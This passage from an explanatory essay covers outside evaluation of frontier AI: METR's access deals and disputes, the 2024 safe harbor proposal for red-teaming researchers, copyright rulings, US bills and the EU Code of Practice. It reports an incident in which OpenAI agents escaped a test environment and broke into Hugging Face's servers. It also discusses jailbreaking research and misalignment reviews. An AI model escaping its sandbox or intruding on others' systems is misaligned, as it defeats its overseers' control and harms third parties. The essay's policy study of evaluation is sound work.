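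Defenders of these arrangements reply that an evaluator who refused the companies' terms would leave the public with no outside test. That is roughly true of tests before release, since no company had to admit anyone, but less true of outside testing in general, because an evaluator can still buy access to the released product. Accepting poor terms can also mislead people, who may take a pilot for an audit, as some did with METR's test of GPT-4. METR's practice of printing its terms beside its results is probably the best available answer, because the test can go ahead and readers who read the notes can judge how much to discount the results.

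### The autumn of 2026

An Anthropic employee had argued online that no third party was yet able to do a strong audit. METR staff conceded that they could not promise thorough tests of every leading company at short notice, but thought the companies' limited willingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. Among other things, they suggested placing a METR employee inside a company to observe how it worked.

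METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its assessments. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can avoid financial dependence by refusing payment, but a team that works inside a company with that company's permission will find operational independence harder.

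Relations at OpenAI were more strained. The company had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

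Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three fired researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

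OpenAI rejected this account. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information," as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say publicly what information was involved, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right. Even if OpenAI is right, the episode could make employees more cautious with evaluators. Outside testers depend on candid answers from staff, so access granted by contract is less useful if staff are afraid of saying too much.

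On October 20 METR published a review of Anthropic's latest report on the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Anthropic could have vetoed the review under terms that predated the new access, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

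METR's next two publications about Anthropic, both from November 5, came under newer terms. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether any finding depended on them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it had freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want confidential information to help other developers. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with the company, saying it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

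## The 2024 safe harbor proposal and the attempts to legislate

METR and Apollo Research needed an invitation to test a model before release. Anyone with an account could test a released model, but in early 2024 the leading companies' terms of service forbade much of that work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the companies promise not to punish researchers who tested their models in good faith. The paper appeared on March 5, 2024, and had 23 authors, most of them at American universities. More than 350 people signed the accompanying open letter.

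### What the terms of service forbade

A company's usage policy forbids users from seeking outputs such as hate speech or abusive images, but researchers have to request these outputs to test whether a model will produce them. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection (which made a chatbot) and Midjourney (which makes an image generator) also prohibited common research methods such as jailbreaking. A company could respond to violations by closing the user's account without explanation or going to court. Longpre and colleagues accept that these rules exist to deter malicious users, but object that the companies never made clear when testing was allowed, even though several publicly praised outside research.

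"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. The paper omits most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or whether any were justified. Losing an account can also stop a researcher's other projects. Some researchers reportedly chose milder problems, such as harmful text instead of harmful images, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2 because they could download it and test it on their own computers without risking suspension.

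These reports came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, a sample the authors call imperfect. It leaves out people whom the legal risk had deterred entirely, which would understate the problem. But the people it includes had chosen to do this kind of research and had an interest in looser rules.

The paper's comparison of seven companies, the six above and Cohere, is better supported because it uses their published policies. None of the seven gave full legal protection to safety research. Anthropic and Meta protected only security work, such as finding ways into other people's accounts, and kept "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its model if testers reported the harmful outputs. Only Google and Inflection gave users any real explanation when they enforced their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection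 and Midjourney had an appeals process.

Published policies don't show how companies behave. Midjourney's policy on appeals was better than most, yet "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes the company as repeatedly suspending one researcher without warning or justification.

### The legal and technical safe harbors

The legal safe harbor is meant to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or beyond what it authorized. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software. A company offering the safe harbor would treat good-faith research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under Section 1201,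 and waive any of its own terms that forbade the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" treats as most important the condition that the company can't be the sole judge of good faith, since it could otherwise withdraw the protection from anyone whose results it disliked.

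A company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts, so the authors also proposed a technical safe harbor. In one version, companies let universities, nonprofits or a government research program decide beforehand who gets access. Each institution gives its researchers traceable access keys and is responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data. In the other version, the company can still suspend an account, but the researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets the account back if the work was legitimate. The paper's appendix combines the two by having researchers register their plans in advance, so the company can check a flagged account against the register.

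In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, test only the agreed systems, and avoid harming users or touching their data. They must also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Midjourney repeatedly suspended the accounts of the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, over his research into whether it would produce close copies of copyrighted images. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses. In its terms, Midjourney also warned users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

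If Midjourney had offered a legal safe harbor, it could not have sued an artist for running these tests if the artist followed the disclosure rules. A film studio could still have sued over the copied images, and Midjourney's statement of good faith might have helped the artist's defense but would not have ended the case.

With a technical safe harbor, the artist could have registered the test through a university or nonprofit. If Midjourney's filters then flagged the account, the company would have had the plan on file. Without prior review, the artist could have appealed and shown that the prompts were consistent with a study of copying. Midjourney could not have refused because the findings might help people sue it, since the proposal bars companies from limiting research that is against their interests.

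But the appendix suggests that companies check whether an account belongs to a recognized research institution. An artist working alone would fail that check unless an institution agreed to sponsor them. The 90-day delay also makes less sense here than for a jailbreak, since a company can't easily patch a model that has learned to copy films.

### Misuse and the limits of a promise

One objection is that bad actors would claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, protection would depend on what people did, which a court or reviewer would judge afterwards. Someone who extracted instructions for a weapon and told nobody about the flaw would break the disclosure rules and lose the protection.

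Judging research after the fact works well for lawsuits, because a court can wait for the evidence. It works less well for account suspensions, because a model may have given out dangerous information long before anyone reviews an appeal. The proposal reduces this risk by letting a company suspend an unregistered account at once, and even a registered one if the company still has concerns. Someone posing as a researcher would therefore gain a chance to appeal, and the company would have to spend time on false claims. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" concedes that these trade-offs need more empirical study.

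A company can't waive criminal liability. Producing some kinds of images is a crime in some places even for research, and some violations of the two American laws are crimes as well. The paper suggests that governments issue guidance like the US Justice Department's 2022 policy, which said that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. The safe harbors would apply only to released systems. They would not give researchers access to models before release or to a model's internals, though the paper recommends that any company offering such access should offer the protections too.

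### What the companies changed

In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security work to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research." The paper describes this as the closest thing to a full legal safe harbor among the seven companies, but says its scope is unclear. For example, the word "academic" might exclude an independent artist.

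Anthropic took a narrower step in August 2024, when it invited researchers to attack a new safety system and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many topics. The program paid for work that the usual terms discouraged, but Anthropic chose who could take part.

Some supporters hoped that voluntary promises would lead to deeper change. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) backed the open letter, which ARVA member Borhane Blili-Hamelin had helped write. ARVA argued that a company that sets up a process for receiving reports can also build the capacity to fix the problems reported. It drew on work such as a report on bug bounties by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group.

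A year later, progress was modest. In the post *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) wrote that independent evaluation still lacked legal protection. Companies that paid outsiders for finding flaws in AI systems often limited the rewards to security problems, and many offered only an email address for reports. The post summarizes *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, whose 34 authors included people from Google and Microsoft.

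Under the new safe harbor wording, which favored researchers more clearly, a company should refrain from legal action unless it has evidence that a researcher broke its rules. The proposal also addressed how flaws are reported. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but researchers tend to tell only one company, or nobody. The proposal therefore included a standard report form that covers how to reproduce a flaw and how often it appears. It also included a coordination center that would pass reports to every affected company and set a date for publication. The center could save researchers a great deal of work, but it would also hold a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

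### The copyright decision

The US government had a chance to remove one of the legal risks itself, because the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from Section 1201 every three years. Petitioners asked for an exemption for research into biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs from generative AI.

Opponents called the request premature and too broad, according to the Federal Register (2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, supported an exemption. It thought Section 1201 did not apply to most of the research but might cover certain prompts. The head of the Copyright Office recommended refusal because the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption would not change. The Librarian of Congress agreed in October 2024 and urged Congress to consider the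 issue. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201," as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

The refusal left some legal uncertainty about prompts, but its reasoning supports the case for a technical safe harbor, since an exemption would not have reopened suspended accounts.

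### Bills and laws in the United States

American legislators concentrated on what developers must do and disclose. The table compares their bills with the European and voluntary rules.

| Measure | Outside testing | Access for evaluators | Protection for outside researchers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yearly outside audit of compliance | For the hired auditor | None | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
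| California SB 53 | Optional, but developers must disclose its use | No guarantee | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional | No guarantee | None | Governor signed it in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Mandatory federal program | For the government | None | Not passed by the end of 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | Yes | For evaluators with access under the Code | Voluntary; final text July 2025 |
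| AEF-1 | Sets terms for evaluators | Evaluators request it | None | Voluntary |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed the law and its own safety plan, which is different from testing the model for dangerous abilities. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

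Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbors for third-party evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, protects certain employees who report serious risks but contains no safe harbor for outsiders.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to report how far they involved third-party evaluators. A company can comply by reporting that it involved none. The law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, so a firm promise of outside testing could become enforceable. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most of the 12 frameworks they studied used phrases such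 as "may consider" for important steps. A company that promises only to consider outside testing is unlikely to be fined for not doing it.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Bommasani and colleagues described an earlier draft that included yearly third-party audits, but the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed did not include them. Amendments agreed with the legislature made the act similar to SB 53.

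In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release advanced models without taking part. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data and even weights, which the companies had refused to give the British government. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would give federal testers access, but university researchers and organizations like METR would gain no right to test models.

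### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not explicitly require outsiders to take part. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act, goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. Those evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and must agree to protect its confidential information. The company must give them adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, the chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. It must not store or analyze their test inputs and outputs without permission.

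The Code gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. METR had 10 to 15 days for o1-preview and o3. Because the 20-day figure is an example, a company that allows less time does not automatically break the Code.

Companies can skip outside testing if a model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. Most new frontier models should not qualify for this exception, because a model must generally score no higher than the older one on relevant tests. Companies can also skip outside testing if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluator, but they must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could become a loophole if companies set the qualifications too high, though the existence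 of groups such as METR and Apollo makes it harder to argue that no suitable evaluator exists.

After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access for further research. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These terms are close to the two safe harbors proposed in 2024, and the wait is shorter than the usual 90 days. But the company selects the evaluators by criteria it publishes, so someone who only opens an account may have no protection.

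### A standard for evaluators

Evaluators also wrote rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organizations, planned to release a standard called AEF-1 at its launch in San Diego. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists staff from METR and the RAND Corporation among the speakers at the launch. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has described how it applies the standard.

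SecureBio asks for model versions without safety filters, reports which versions it received, and says publicly if its access was inadequate. It chooses its own methods and accepts no payment that depends on the results. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, which it discloses. Developers see a report before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavorable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions.

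These terms are better than those of METR's 2023 pilots. They also let an evaluator point to a shared standard when a company asks for a veto, instead of negotiating alone. But AEF-1 binds only the evaluators who adopt it. A developer that dislikes the terms can still turn those evaluators away and hire a less demanding one.
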